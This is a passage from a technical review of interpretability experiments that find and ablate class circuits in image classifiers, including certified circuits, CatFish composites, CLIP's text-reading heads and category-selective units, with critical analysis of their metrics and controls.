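Since every class has its own circuit, researchers can compare the circuits of different classes. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Andrade and Konkle found that most pairs of classes have very similar circuits, though some have quite separate ones. In the smaller circuits of the other 2025 study, the overlap ranged from under 1% to over 99%.

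These figures depend on the size of the circuits, because large circuits overlap by chance. If two circuits each keep a share *p* of the connections at random, their expected similarity is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The overlap expected by chance is 38% for circuits that keep 54.7% of the network and under 3% for circuits that keep 5%. An overlap of 40% would be unremarkable in the first study and very large in the second. Ablation can hardly separate two classes whose circuits share 99% of their connections, because removing either circuit would remove nearly all of the other, so both classes should fail together.

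The 2026 circuits show where in the network the sharing occurs. They keep about 93% of the weights in layer 1 on average, less in each later convolutional layer, and only 5.2% in layer 6, the first fully connected layer. This is consistent with early channels detecting edges for every class. But in the common version of AlexNet, layer 1 has about 23,000 weights and layer 6 about 38 million, so a circuit keeps about 90 times as many weights in layer 6 as in layer 1. The overall figure of 6% therefore mostly describes the fully connected layers. The network also uses each weight in layer 1 more often, applying it at thousands of positions in the image.

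The scoring method may also affect how much of layer 1 a circuit keeps. When Hamblin and colleagues kept the top tenth of connections by raw score, their circuits included almost all of the first layer's connections. When they first rescaled the scores within each layer to run from 0 to 1, the circuits included only 35 to 60% of them. Neither version was better for every channel. The 2026 method sets each layer's share by measured loss, which is a better reason to keep 93% of layer 1 than a high raw score.

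Andrade and colleagues found that the median connection in layer 6 belongs to just 3 of the 1,000 circuits. If each circuit keeps 5.2% of the layer, however, each connection belongs to 52 circuits on average. Half of the connections belong to three or fewer, so the other half must average about 100. If connections were assigned to circuits at random, nearly all of them would belong to between 30 and 75 circuits. Layer 6 therefore seems to combine a heavily shared core with many connections that serve hardly any class.

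Many connections in the fully connected layers are shared almost exclusively among circuits for animate classes, such as animals, or among circuits for inanimate ones. A removal experiment could test whether the network depends on this division. If it does, cutting the connections that only animal circuits use should lower accuracy on animals but not on vehicles or teapots. Until someone does this, the overlap shows only which connections the pruning kept, and the network might have substitutes for them elsewhere.

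### Circuits that survive changes to the photographs

Any method that builds a circuit from photographs can be misled by coincidences in those photographs. If several of the minivans have a dog beside them, channels that respond to dogs may end up in the minivan circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Alaa Anani, Tobias Lorenz and colleagues try to exclude such channels by finding the circuit many times from different subsets of the photographs.

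Their main experiments use ResNet-101. They take the outputs of the network's four stages, with 3,840 channels in total, score every channel on 50 validation photographs of one class, and keep the top fraction in each stage. Of the three scores they tried, an attribution score they call relevance worked best. They then repeat this ordinary circuit-finding 1,000 times, each time deleting every photograph with a probability of 0.6, so that about 20 remain. A channel enters the final circuit if more than 95% of the runs select it, with a statistical margin for the limited number of runs. If fewer than 5% select it, the method certifies it as outside the circuit. In between, the method abstains, and the channel is also left out.

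This procedure comes with a guarantee, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 photographs. In 60% of the possible runs, the random deletion would have dropped that photograph anyway, so those runs give the same result as before. Only the other 40% can change. A channel that more than 95% of runs selected will therefore still have more than 95 − 40 = 55%, which is a majority. If *p* is the deletion probability, τ the threshold and *r* the number of changes, the runs that miss all the changed photographs make up a share p^r of the total, and the channel keeps its majority as long as

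τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5

The largest whole number that satisfies this is the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to a radius of 1. With two changes, the worst case is 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31, so the majority could be lost. The same bound covers adding or deleting a photograph.

Anani and colleagues write that within this radius the circuit "provably remains unchanged". This is somewhat stronger than what the calculation shows, which is that a channel can't go from being certified as part of the circuit to being certified as outside it. A channel that falls from 96% to 56% keeps its majority but no longer passes the 95% threshold, so a new run of the whole method would abstain on it and leave it out.

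A radius of 1 is also small for a set of 50. Raising the deletion probability to p = 0.99 increases the radius to 59, but leaves an average of only half a photograph per run. Anani and colleagues found that large radii ruin the circuits when a class has only 50 photographs but work well when it has 1,000. The circuits seem steadier than the guarantee requires. When the team repeated the procedure 40 times with different random deletions, the circuits for a class overlapped by 97% on average.

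Stability under such changes is only indirect evidence that the circuit represents the concept. Deleting photographs exposes channels that depend on a few unusual ones, but if nearly every minivan in the set stands on asphalt, almost every run will select the asphalt channel, and the method will certify it. The certified radius covers only which channels belong to the circuit, while *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous region of inputs.

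To test each circuit, Anani and colleagues set all channels outside it in the four stages to zero and measured accuracy on photographs of the circuit's own class. They did this for 100 classes, or 6 for OOD-CV, a collection that shows objects in unusual settings and poses. The table gives the results for circuits found with the relevance score.

| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
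|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet, blurred | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits kept 34% of the channels and the ordinary ones kept 70%. The first row probably makes the circuits look slightly better than they are, because they were tested on the same 50 photographs used to produce them. In every row, the circuit figures are for the size that did best on that collection, whereas the full network has only one size.

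The last row is the most surprising because a third of ResNet-101's channels, with no further training, appear to classify ImageNet-A pictures more accurately than people do. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by collecting photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, discarding those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and keeping clear pictures from the rest. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, so this selection also makes the whole network's accuracy low, at 7%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the pictures correctly.

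### Why a part can beat the whole

Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to certification removing channels that only some of the runs select. They argue that these channels are likely to reflect backgrounds and other incidental features, and that they mislead the full network when the background changes. A comparison supports part of this explanation. When they used the same 1,000 runs but kept every channel selected by more than half of them, the resulting circuits did better than ordinary ones but clearly worse than certified ones. The channels on which the runs disagree therefore do lower accuracy on the target class.

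However, a channel can lower accuracy on a class without being spurious. A channel that supports "cab" may detect cabs well, but removing it will raise accuracy on minivans if the full network misclassifies some minivans as cabs. In the extreme case, the network labels every photograph "minivan" and scores 100% on minivans.

Keeping only the circuit for one class can push a network towards that class, even on images of something else. Suppose the "minivan" logit is the activation of a wheel channel plus 0.3 times that of a channel for shiny surfaces, and the "teapot" logit is the activation of a spout channel plus 0.2 times that of the shiny channel. On a photograph of a teapot, the wheel channel is at 0, the spout channel at 8 and the shiny channel at 5, so the full network gives "minivan" 1.5 and "teapot" 9. Keeping only the wheel and shiny channels, which make up the "minivan" circuit,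 leaves "minivan" at 1.5 but lowers "teapot" to 1, so the network labels the teapot a minivan.

The test hides such mistakes because it runs minivan photographs only through the minivan circuit and teapot photographs only through the teapot circuit. Choosing the circuit requires knowing the correct label, so someone with an unlabelled photograph wouldn't know which one to use.

An appendix to the February 2026 version of *Certified Circuits* does include a test on other classes, which the appendices of the later version leave out. It gives each circuit's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of classes other than its own, with slightly different figures for the target class:

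| | Channels kept | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 81% | 83% |
| Certified, chosen by rank | 69% | 83% | 79% |
| Certified, chosen by activation | 61% | 84% | 65% |
| Certified, chosen by relevance | 34% | 96% | 1% |

Anani and colleagues reasonably count the 1% as a success, because a circuit for one class shouldn't be able to recognise the others. But a network that always predicted the target class would get almost the same two numbers, 100% and 0%. The circuit is selective for minivans only if it mislabels teapots as something else, such as "bucket" or "vase", rather than as "minivan". The paper doesn't report the false-alarm rate, which is how often the circuit labels images of other classes "minivan", but it could be counted from the same test runs.

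In the table, the two circuits that can still recognise other classes gain only 2 or 3 points on their own class, and the large gain comes with the loss of the ability to recognise other classes. This pattern is suggestive, but the relevance circuits are also much smaller, so some of that loss would occur even in a perfectly selective circuit.

On a fourth collection, ImageNet-O, the certified circuits scored 98% and the full network 81%. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from pictures of things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to one of them, so no answer the network can give is correct. The "accuracy" is therefore most likely the share of pictures that received the same wrong label as before. If so, 98% is a false-alarm rate for pictures that resemble the target class, and the circuits raise more false alarms than the full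 network. Removing spurious channels should have reduced false alarms.

When experimenters count false alarms, the part of the network they keep usually does slightly worse than the full network. This was true of the ski-resort channels that Bau and colleagues kept, and of Andrade and Konkle's circuits. The exception is the other 2025 study, in which Andrade and colleagues found a peak of 188% even though CSA subtracts false alarms.

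CSA does subtract false alarms, but they lower the score very little. Photographs of the other 999 classes outnumber those of the target by 999 to 1, so a false-alarm rate of 1% lowers the score by only one point but represents many mistakes. For a class with the average baseline of 52.3%, 188% would mean a CSA of about 98%, which a circuit could reach with 99% hits and 1% false alarms. With 30 test photographs per class, that is about 30 correct answers of "minivan" and 300 incorrect ones. The full network averages about 14 false alarms per class on the same photographs, so its answer of "minivan" is far more trustworthy.

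Two features of the Harvard method could push circuits in this direction. The first is the added constant, which is chosen to maximise CSA. This choice will raise the target logit as long as the gain from extra hits exceeds the small loss from extra false alarms. A fair comparison would give the intact network a constant chosen in the same way, and it would probably also score well above its baseline. The second feature is the score used for pruning. Hamblin and colleagues removed its sign, but Andrade and Konkle describe an average of signed contributions. With signed scores, the weights that reduce the target logit on photographs of its own class score lowest, so pruning removes them first.

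Andrade and colleagues hypothesize that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. This is compatible with the false-alarm account. If inhibition stops the network from labeling a cab "minivan", removing inhibition will produce more hits on minivans and more mistakes on cabs. The 2026 circuits, which keep excitatory and inhibitory connections in balance, beat the full network by only 2%. This suggests that much of the earlier gain came from losing inhibition.

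A stricter test would compare the circuits' outputs with one another. For each photograph, the experimenter would run all 1,000 circuits, take one logit from each, and choose the class with the highest. A circuit that responded strongly to every photograph would then cause photographs of other classes to be misclassified, lowering overall accuracy. If the combined circuits still classified ImageNet-A far better than the full network, the claim that the removed channels had been causing the network's errors would be much more convincing.

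## Experiments on networks whose concepts are known in advance

ImageNet's labels record which photographs show minivans, but nobody knows whether an ordinary classifier recognises them by their wheels, their windows, the asphalt under them or some feature that has no name. If removing a "wheel" circuit barely reduces accuracy on minivans, the experimenter may have found the wrong channels, or the network may never have relied on wheels. To avoid this ambiguity, the experimenter can build images from parts chosen in advance, train a network on them, and test whether removing a circuit impairs recognition of one part but not the other.

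Rajaram and colleagues experimented on a network whose concepts were known in advance, using a set of composite images called CatFish. Their method, cross-layer attribution, was one of the earliest automatic ways to find circuits in image networks, and researchers now use it as a baseline for newer methods.

### Images made of two known objects

For CatFish, Rajaram and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes with clearly different meanings, among them "tabby", "pajama", "joystick", "loafer" and "sports car", and combined them into 20 pairs, each treated as its own class. To make a "tabby-pajama" image, a program shrinks one photograph from each class to 100 by 100 pixels and places them without overlap on a 300-by-300-pixel background in ImageNet's average colour. They made 3,000 training images per class, used different source photographs for the test images, and retrained InceptionV1 to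 name the pairs.

With 20 classes that each combine two of ten concepts, each concept belongs to four classes on average. Removing a tabby circuit should therefore harm recognition of the tabby classes and leave the other 16 or so unaffected.

This answer key describes the images rather than what the network learned, so the network could have learned each pair as a whole. That is unlikely, because InceptionV1 already had an output class for each of the ten objects before the retraining. But this earlier training also makes the test easier, because a network probably has stronger and more concentrated channels for objects it was trained to classify than for a part such as a wheel.

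### Tracing a circuit from layer to layer

Cross-layer attribution scores every pair of channels in neighbouring layers. For channel *m* in one layer and channel *n* in the next, the score is

A(m, n) = average over images of |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

where ‖a_n‖ is the overall size of channel *n*'s activations, the square root of the sum of their squares. A high score means that *m* is active on these images and that raising it would raise *n*. The gradient keeps its sign, so channels that suppress the next layer score low, and the resulting circuits consist mostly of excitatory connections.

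The experimenter chooses the number of channels, *K*, to keep in each layer. In the lowest layer, the search takes the *K* channels with the highest total scores towards all channels in the next layer. In each later layer, it takes the *K* channels with the highest total scores from the channels already chosen in the layer below. It then sweeps down and up through the layers, choosing each layer's channels again by their total scores with the channels currently chosen in the adjacent layers, until the choices stop changing.

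The sweeps can correct a bad start. Suppose an asphalt channel has scores of 3, 2 and 2 towards channels for cars, roads and kerbs, while a wheel channel has scores of 5, 0.5 and 0.5. With *K* = 1, the search starts from the asphalt channel, because its scores total 7 and the wheel channel's total 6. It then adds the car channel, towards which asphalt has its highest score. When the search sweeps back down, the wheel channel replaces the asphalt channel because its score towards the car channel is higher, at 5 compared with 3.

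Rajaram and colleagues tested the method on the car circuit in the original InceptionV1, using 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, with five channels per layer. It recovered all four channels that Olah and colleagues had found, along with others that respond to cars. Three of the four are in mixed4b, and five channels drawn at random from the 512 in that layer would include all three about once in 2 million draws. That figure makes the agreement look a little more impressive than it is, because Olah and colleagues had worked from the weights, and the gradients between layers that the method uses depend on the same weights.

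### Cutting the sports car circuit

The group searched the last three layers of the retrained network for a circuit for each of the ten concepts, using 25 images per concept. Each image showed two examples of the same thing, such as two tabbies.

They then cut connections instead of removing whole channels. They ran an image through the network and stored all the activations. On a second run, they set the circuit's channels in the lowest of the three layers to zero, let the next layer respond, and then reset every channel of that layer outside the circuit to its stored value. This cuts only the connections from the circuit's channels in one layer to its channels in the next.

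When the network was shown a sports car with a loafer after its sports car circuit had been cut, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that contains a loafer, including "pajama-loafer" and "shopping cart-loafer". An example with invented logits shows why this is the right pattern. Suppose that four of 20 classes contain a loafer and four contain a sports car, and that each object in the image adds 6 to the logit of every class that contains it. "Sports car-loafer" has a logit of 12, six other classes have 6, and the remaining 13 have 0, so the correct class gets a probability of 98.5%. Without the evidence for the sports car, all four loafer classes have a logit of 6 and the other 16 have 0, so each loafer class gets about 25%.

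Losing the concept completely should therefore lower accuracy on these images to about 25%. A network with general damage would also give answers without loafers, and one reduced to guessing would be right 5% of the time. The pattern of wrong answers is better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because it shows what the network has lost and that it can still recognise the loafer.

Across all ten concepts, removing a concept's circuit sharply lowered accuracy on the classes that contain the concept and slightly raised it on the others. Rajaram and colleagues attribute the gains to the network wrongly choosing the affected classes less often. Removing larger and larger tabby circuits gradually lowered the probability the network assigned to the correct tabby class.

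They also searched for circuits for whole pairs. The "tabby-pajama" circuit overlapped heavily with the tabby and pajama circuits combined. In one comparison, the "tabby-pajama" and "tabby-joystick" circuits shared five channels, and the photographs that activate these channels most strongly show tabbies. If the network had learned each pair as a whole, the circuits should have had less in common.

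### Why the most active channels are the hardest comparison

The group compared their circuits with three other selections of the same size. Cutting random channels or those with the largest weights had almost no effect. Cutting the most active channels lowered accuracy noticeably, but cutting the circuits lowered it much more.

The comparison with the most active channels matters most, because random channels are often barely active. The *K* most active channels contain at least as much activation as any other *K* channels in the layer, so if removing a circuit of *K* channels does more harm, the amount of activation removed cannot explain the extra harm. Rajaram and colleagues found that the circuits and the most active channels had little overlap, so many very active channels seem to have little influence on the network's answer.

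However, cutting connections favours their method. The search picks channels in neighbouring layers that are strongly connected to each other, and the experiment then cuts those connections. The most active channels in two layers may hardly be connected, so cutting the connections between them may do little even if both groups are important. Random selection is an even weaker baseline. If two layers have 832 channels each and the experimenter picks 50 at random from each, the cut affects 6% of the channels but only 0.36% of the connections between the layers. Zeroing all the selected channels, instead of cutting the connections between them, would have been a fairer comparison and might well have narrowed the gap.

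### A concept with a fixed location

In CatFish the experimenter knows the concepts but still has to find where the network represents them. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, also chose the location in advance. They trained a tiny autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Each input was a single colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue. The network turned it into a vector **z** of four numbers, scaled to length 1.

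To place red on the first axis, they added a penalty during training for colours labelled red:

1 − **z** · **v**, with **v** = (1, 0, 0, 0)

The penalty is zero when the vector points exactly along the axis. Labels on about 83 of 96,064 training samples were enough.

Damage was measured as the mean squared error of the reconstructed colour, which was close to zero before any intervention. Always answering middle grey would give an error of 0.25. Subtracting the red component from vectors on the red side of the first axis raised the error for pure red to 0.28 and left the other test colours intact. Zeroing all the weights into and out of that axis raised the error to 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, its opposite. Training had put red at the positive end of the axis, and the network had used the negative end for cyan.

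To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a version with five numbers and added penalties that pushed other colours off the red axis. Zeroing the weights then raised the error for red to 0.34, about what random colours would give, and left cyan intact. These figures come from a single run, chosen as the most selective of the best candidates among 60. Across all 60 runs, the fit between damage and similarity to red had an average R² of 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15), compared with 0.98 in the chosen run.

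The experiment distinguishes whether a circuit represents a concept from whether it represents only that concept, a difference that labelling the circuit tends to obscure. The penalty on labelled reds ensured that red was on the axis, but further penalties were needed to keep everything else off it. An experimenter who tested only red would have judged both networks successful.

It is relevant to image classifiers only as an illustration of that point. A channel after a ReLU is never negative, so it can't use negative values for an opposite concept, as the red axis did for cyan. Its positive values can still represent unrelated things, such as cars and dogs in InceptionV1. More importantly, everything the autoencoder uses to reconstruct a colour must pass through four or five numbers, so it is unlikely to have a backup for red elsewhere. A classifier has hundreds of channels per layer and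 often several parallel routes. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether anchoring would work in networks with connections that bypass layers, or with many anchored concepts at once.

### From composites to ordinary photographs

CatFish is also simpler than ordinary photographs, though far more complex than single colours. Its plain background removes the roads and living rooms that a network might otherwise use as evidence. Its concepts were chosen to be unlike one another, whereas cabs and minivans share most of their parts. The circuits were found using objects on a uniform background, so they may work less well on other backgrounds. *Certified Circuits* gives the example of a crocodile circuit found from photographs taken on land, which may work poorly for crocodiles in water.

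Rajaram and colleagues ran one test on ordinary photographs, using the original InceptionV1. They replaced the activations along the car circuit's connections with those from a picture of a banana, then used KL divergence to measure how much the output probabilities changed on photographs of sports cars. The change was larger than for circuits chosen by weight, by attribution to the car classes' outputs, or at random. This suggests that the method also finds influential channels outside CatFish. But the comparison left out the most active channels, and KL divergence gives the total change in the probabilities without showing which classes gained or lost. Dogs would have been the obvious second class to test, because the circuit extends into mixed4d, where cars and dogs share channels.

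A later comparison on ordinary photographs is less favourable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) re-implemented cross-layer attribution and applied it to three vision transformers, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Its circuits consist of features found by sparse autoencoders instead of channels. The table gives the results for a transformer trained on labelled images, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

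| Circuit | Logit preserved when kept alone | Logit lost when removed | Effect on the circuit's later features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Cross-layer attribution | 56.3% | 92.5% | 57.2% |
| The newer method | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |

Random removal already destroys 78% of the logit, so the middle column hardly separates the methods. The other two columns show that features chosen by cross-layer attribution influence one another slightly more strongly than those chosen by the newer method, but preserve much less of the answer. This follows from the formula, which scores effects on the next layer and does not include the class logits. In CatFish, the last layers probably do little besides identifying the two objects, so a channel that strongly affects the next layer is likely to affect the answer too. This assumption is less safe with a thousand classes.

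The method's weakness may also depend on the network. Kwon and colleagues found that, in the last block of ResNet-50, the output changed slightly faster when they removed connections in the order given by cross-layer attribution than when they used their own scores.

### A circuit that reads misleading labels

Experimenters can also add a known concept to real photographs by writing on them. CLIP, a network from OpenAI, learns to match images with captions, and it classifies a photograph by choosing the label whose text fits best. It also learns to read text in images, so it may classify an apple as an iPod if the apple has a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it taped to the front.

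Rajaram and colleagues collected photographs of red and green traffic lights and overlaid each with text naming the wrong colour. CLIP correctly identified the colour of only 3% of the lights. Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP was following the text almost every time. They used cross-layer attribution on only 50 images to find a circuit for the text. They then zeroed the circuit's channels and held all others in the searched layers at their normal values. Accuracy rose to 87% after they pruned 6% of the connections in one layer.

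After the removal, accuracy rose above the 50% expected from guessing because CLIP went back to using the colour of the light. If the removal had destroyed its ability to recognise both the text and the lights, accuracy would have stopped near 50%. The text and the colour must therefore depend on partly separate channels. The exact figure may be somewhat too high, since the group tried three layers and many circuit sizes and doesn't describe using separate photographs to choose among them. The group also doesn't report accuracy after the removal for traffic lights without text or for unrelated images.

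Larger experiments have since filled that gap for transformer versions of CLIP. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, which move information between patches of the image and into a summary vector that CLIP uses for classification. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention falls on text and switched them off one at a time, keeping each removal only if it improved accuracy on mislabelled images and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by less than one point. The resulting circuit contained at most a tenth of the heads. Across five sizes of CLIP, accuracy on one set of real photographs with misleading notes rose by 12 to 17 points, while accuracy on 100 ordinary ImageNet classes changed by less than one point. When they instead increased how much these heads drew from the image, CLIP followed the text more often. Effects in both directions are harder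 to explain by general damage to the network. Żukowska and colleagues have also traced the connections that carry written labels in CLIP, and weakened their effect by subtracting a direction from the activations.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without class labels. Averaged over five networks, suppressing them raised accuracy on the same kind of photographs from 55.1% to 70.8%, compared with 66.1% for Dyslexify. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 81.5% to 81.1%. They also tried suppressing a head only when its output was larger than is usual for images without text. In the largest network, this reduced the drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs from 2.9 points to 0.4.

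An average loss of 0.4 points over 100 classes could come from a 40-point loss in one class that the network recognises by its lettering. Hufe and colleagues block only the text's route into the summary vector. The text remains elsewhere in the network, and they warn that programs that read CLIP's patches directly may still receive it.

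## Experiments that remove groups chosen by preference or wiring

Most of the circuits described so far came from searches that followed contributions or connections to a chosen answer. Researchers have also removed groups chosen by simpler criteria, such as a shared preference for faces or strong connections among the units. In several of these experiments, they formed the group without using the network's own classes. If removing such a group lowers accuracy much more for a few classes than for the rest, that pattern can't be a product of how the group was chosen.

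### Units that prefer faces, bodies, scenes or words

Damage to the face-selective regions of the brain can leave a patient unable to recognise faces. Neuroscientists locate these regions by showing a person in a scanner a set of different kinds of picture, called a localizer, and looking for places that respond more to faces than to anything else. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, ran the same procedure on a network.

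The network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs, with no labels marking faces or any other category. Its training method, Barlow Twins, rewards a network for giving similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and for making each number in the output carry different information.

The localizer had 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five kinds of picture. In the convolutional layers, a unit was one position in one channel, so removing the selective units could silence a channel in one part of the image and leave it working in another. In fc6, the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written characters by this test, compared with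 14.6% in a network with random weights.

A network trained without labels has no class scores, so Prince and colleagues added a layer that computes a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and trained only that layer. A penalty pushed most of its weights towards zero, so each class depended on relatively few units, although the results also held without the penalty. All their tests measure top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct class is among the five highest scores. With the added layer, the network's top-5 accuracy was 61.5%. They then set every face-selective unit in all seven ReLU layers to zero, left the added layer unchanged, and measured how much accuracy fell for each class. They did the same for the other three groups.

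| Units removed | Classes that lost most |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | several dog breeds, "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body-selective | animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene-selective | some places, large objects |
| Word-selective | insects, "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

The first row makes sense even though ImageNet has no class for human faces, because dogs have faces and photographs of seat belts and cradles often include people.

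To measure the losses fairly, Prince and colleagues split the 50 validation photographs of each class in half, using one half to find the ten classes that each removal harmed most and the other to measure the damage. Removing the face units lowered average accuracy on the ten classes it harmed most by 53.2 points, while removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points on the same classes. That gain could easily be noise, because flipping a tenth of the answers at random on the 250 test photographs would give the average change a standard deviation of 2 points.

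The other pairs of groups showed similar contrasts. Over all 1,000 classes, the losses from removing face units and scene units had a correlation of −0.21. The average correlation over all pairs of groups was 0.02, so the losses from one removal are almost no help in predicting the losses from another. Noise in losses measured on 50 photographs pulls these correlations towards zero, so the contrast on the ten classes is better evidence.

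When Prince and colleagues removed equal numbers of random units from each layer, the losses hardly varied from class to class. Random units are a weak control here too, since few of them are likely to be as active on dogs as the face units. Activity also seems to matter a great deal. The more strongly a class normally activated a group, the more accuracy it lost when they removed the group, with an average correlation of −0.57. Squaring this gives 0.32, so activity accounts for about a third of the variation in losses between classes. The true relationship may be closer, because a class that starts at 20% accuracy can't lose more than 20 points however strongly it activates the group.

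Prince and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that a unit's activity indicates its importance for recognition. The correlation would also arise if every removal did damage in proportion to the activation removed, whatever the units detected. Removing other units that are just as active on dogs but don't prefer faces would help to separate the two explanations.

The pattern held when Prince and colleagues removed fewer units. Removing only the top 1% of face-selective units from each ReLU layer gave a correlation of −0.54 for faces, compared with −0.61 for the full group. Removing face-selective units from only the sixth ReLU layer gave −0.60. When the researchers silenced the face units in the first five ReLU layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell strongly compared with its response to other pictures. The selective units in different layers therefore seem to form a connected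 route, although they were not identified by tracing connections.

The Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity*, a summary of this work, presents the losses as a challenge to the idea that recognising an object requires the entire population of neurons. The losses show that different classes depend on different units, but they are weaker evidence that a class depends on only a few units, because each of the four groups contains about 9% of fc6's units on average.

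The group labels may also be misleading. It isn't obvious why removing "word" units should harm the recognition of insects. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may contain little lettering, or that thin-lined objects such as insects share features with letters. If the second suggestion is right, "thin dark lines" would describe the units better than "words". A localizer shows only which of its six kinds of picture a unit responds to most strongly, and experimenters might have named the same units differently if they had included pictures of beetles.

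### Channels that prefer pleasant or unpleasant pictures

In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach with a property much further from what the network had learned. They searched a VGG-16 trained to name objects for channels that respond to the emotional tone of a picture.

Their pictures came from IAPS and NAPS, two collections used in psychology in which people have rated each picture from unpleasant to pleasant. After leaving out unclear cases, they had 1,027 pictures from IAPS and 1,110 from NAPS, which they converted to greyscale and sorted into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. For each channel, they took the average response to one category, subtracted the average for the other two, and divided by a measure of how much the responses varied. The category with the highest result was the channel's preference. They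 dropped the 20% of channels with the weakest preferences and kept only those with the same preference in both collections.

VGG-16 has no output for emotions, so the researchers replaced its last layer with two outputs, such as "unpleasant" and "not unpleasant", and trained only the connections to those outputs. They trained a separate version for each emotion and each image collection. Then they zeroed the channels that preferred the emotion, one layer at a time.

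They scored recognition by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of "unpleasant" answers that are right) with recall *R* (the share of unpleasant pictures that get that answer):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Pictures | Emotion | F1 intact | F1 after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | pleasant | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| IAPS | neutral | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| IAPS | unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| NAPS | pleasant | 0.70 | 0.49 |
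| NAPS | neutral | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| NAPS | unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Removing the same number of random channels changed almost nothing. The losses were larger in deeper layers, where preferences were also stronger. The table shows the layer with the largest loss in each case, so it somewhat exaggerates the effect of removing channels from a typical layer.

The lowest F1 score was 0.13. About a third of the IAPS pictures are unpleasant, so a network that answered "unpleasant" every time would have a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. Unless the lowest-scoring network's remaining "unpleasant" answers were worse than guesses, it had almost stopped giving that answer and recognised only 7 or 8% of the unpleasant pictures.

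This could happen even if the network could still tell the pictures apart. Channels that prefer unpleasant pictures probably push the answer towards "unpleasant". Without them, the score for "unpleasant" falls on every picture, and most pictures drop below the threshold. Random channels push both ways, so removing them shifts the balance less. Moving the threshold after the removal, or measuring how well the scores still rank the pictures, would show how well the network could still tell them apart.

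Liu and colleagues also amplified the selective channels instead of silencing them. F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.07 at the best amplification strength for each case, while amplifying random channels raised it little or lowered it. These gains are small, but general damage to the network would not produce them.

The comparison with random channels does not show how specific the losses are. If removing the "unpleasant" channels also stopped the network from recognising pleasant pictures, the channels might respond to something that both kinds share, such as people. Liu and colleagues checked that simple visual features could not separate the three categories, and found in a preliminary analysis that channels varied more with emotion than with the type of object. But they acknowledge that faces and animals are harder to rule out as explanations.

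### Predicting brain responses without the selective units

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, found that category-selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for a network's activations to predict brain scans. This seems to contradict Prince and colleagues, but Dipani and Ratan Murty were not testing how well the network recognises objects.

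They located face-, body- and scene-selective units in 35 trained networks, using the same grey localizer as Prince and colleagues. They then fitted a weighted sum of the units in one layer of each network to the scanned responses of each point in a person's face, body or scene brain regions. They fitted the weights on 485 photographs and tested them on 515 others. Predictions were almost as good when they left out the selective units, but substantially worse when they used only those units.

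The difference from the earlier lesions lies in what happens after the removal. Suppose a prediction or a class score is

y = Σ_k w_k a_k

where a_k is the activation of unit *k* and w_k its weight. Prince and colleagues removed units and kept the remaining weights as they were. Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted new weights to the units that were left. Consider two units that always have the same activation on faces, and a score that uses only the first, with weights of 1 and 0. Removing the first unit reduces the score to zero. If the experimenter may then choose new weights, giving the second unit a weight of 1 restores the score completely.

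The refitted test therefore shows whether the rest of the layer still carries the information, and the fixed test shows whether the network was relying on the removed units. Both can be true of the same network. Dipani and Ratan Murty also left the rest of the layer intact, while the lesions in the AlexNet began in its first layer and disturbed every later one. Prince and colleagues had themselves seen signs that other units carry some of the same information, since units that preferred scenes, bodies or words also predicted the brain's face regions reasonably well with ordinary regression.

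In the same study, Dipani and Ratan Murty also tried a second standard localizer, made from colour videos, and it identified very different sets of units in the same layers. Prince and colleagues had checked that their selective units kept their preferences on 400 new colour pictures. They also repeated the face lesion with units chosen by a different rule and got the same correlation of −0.61, but they used the same localizer both times. Another localizer might pick out a different "face" group, and removing that group might harm somewhat different classes.

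### Clusters found from the wiring

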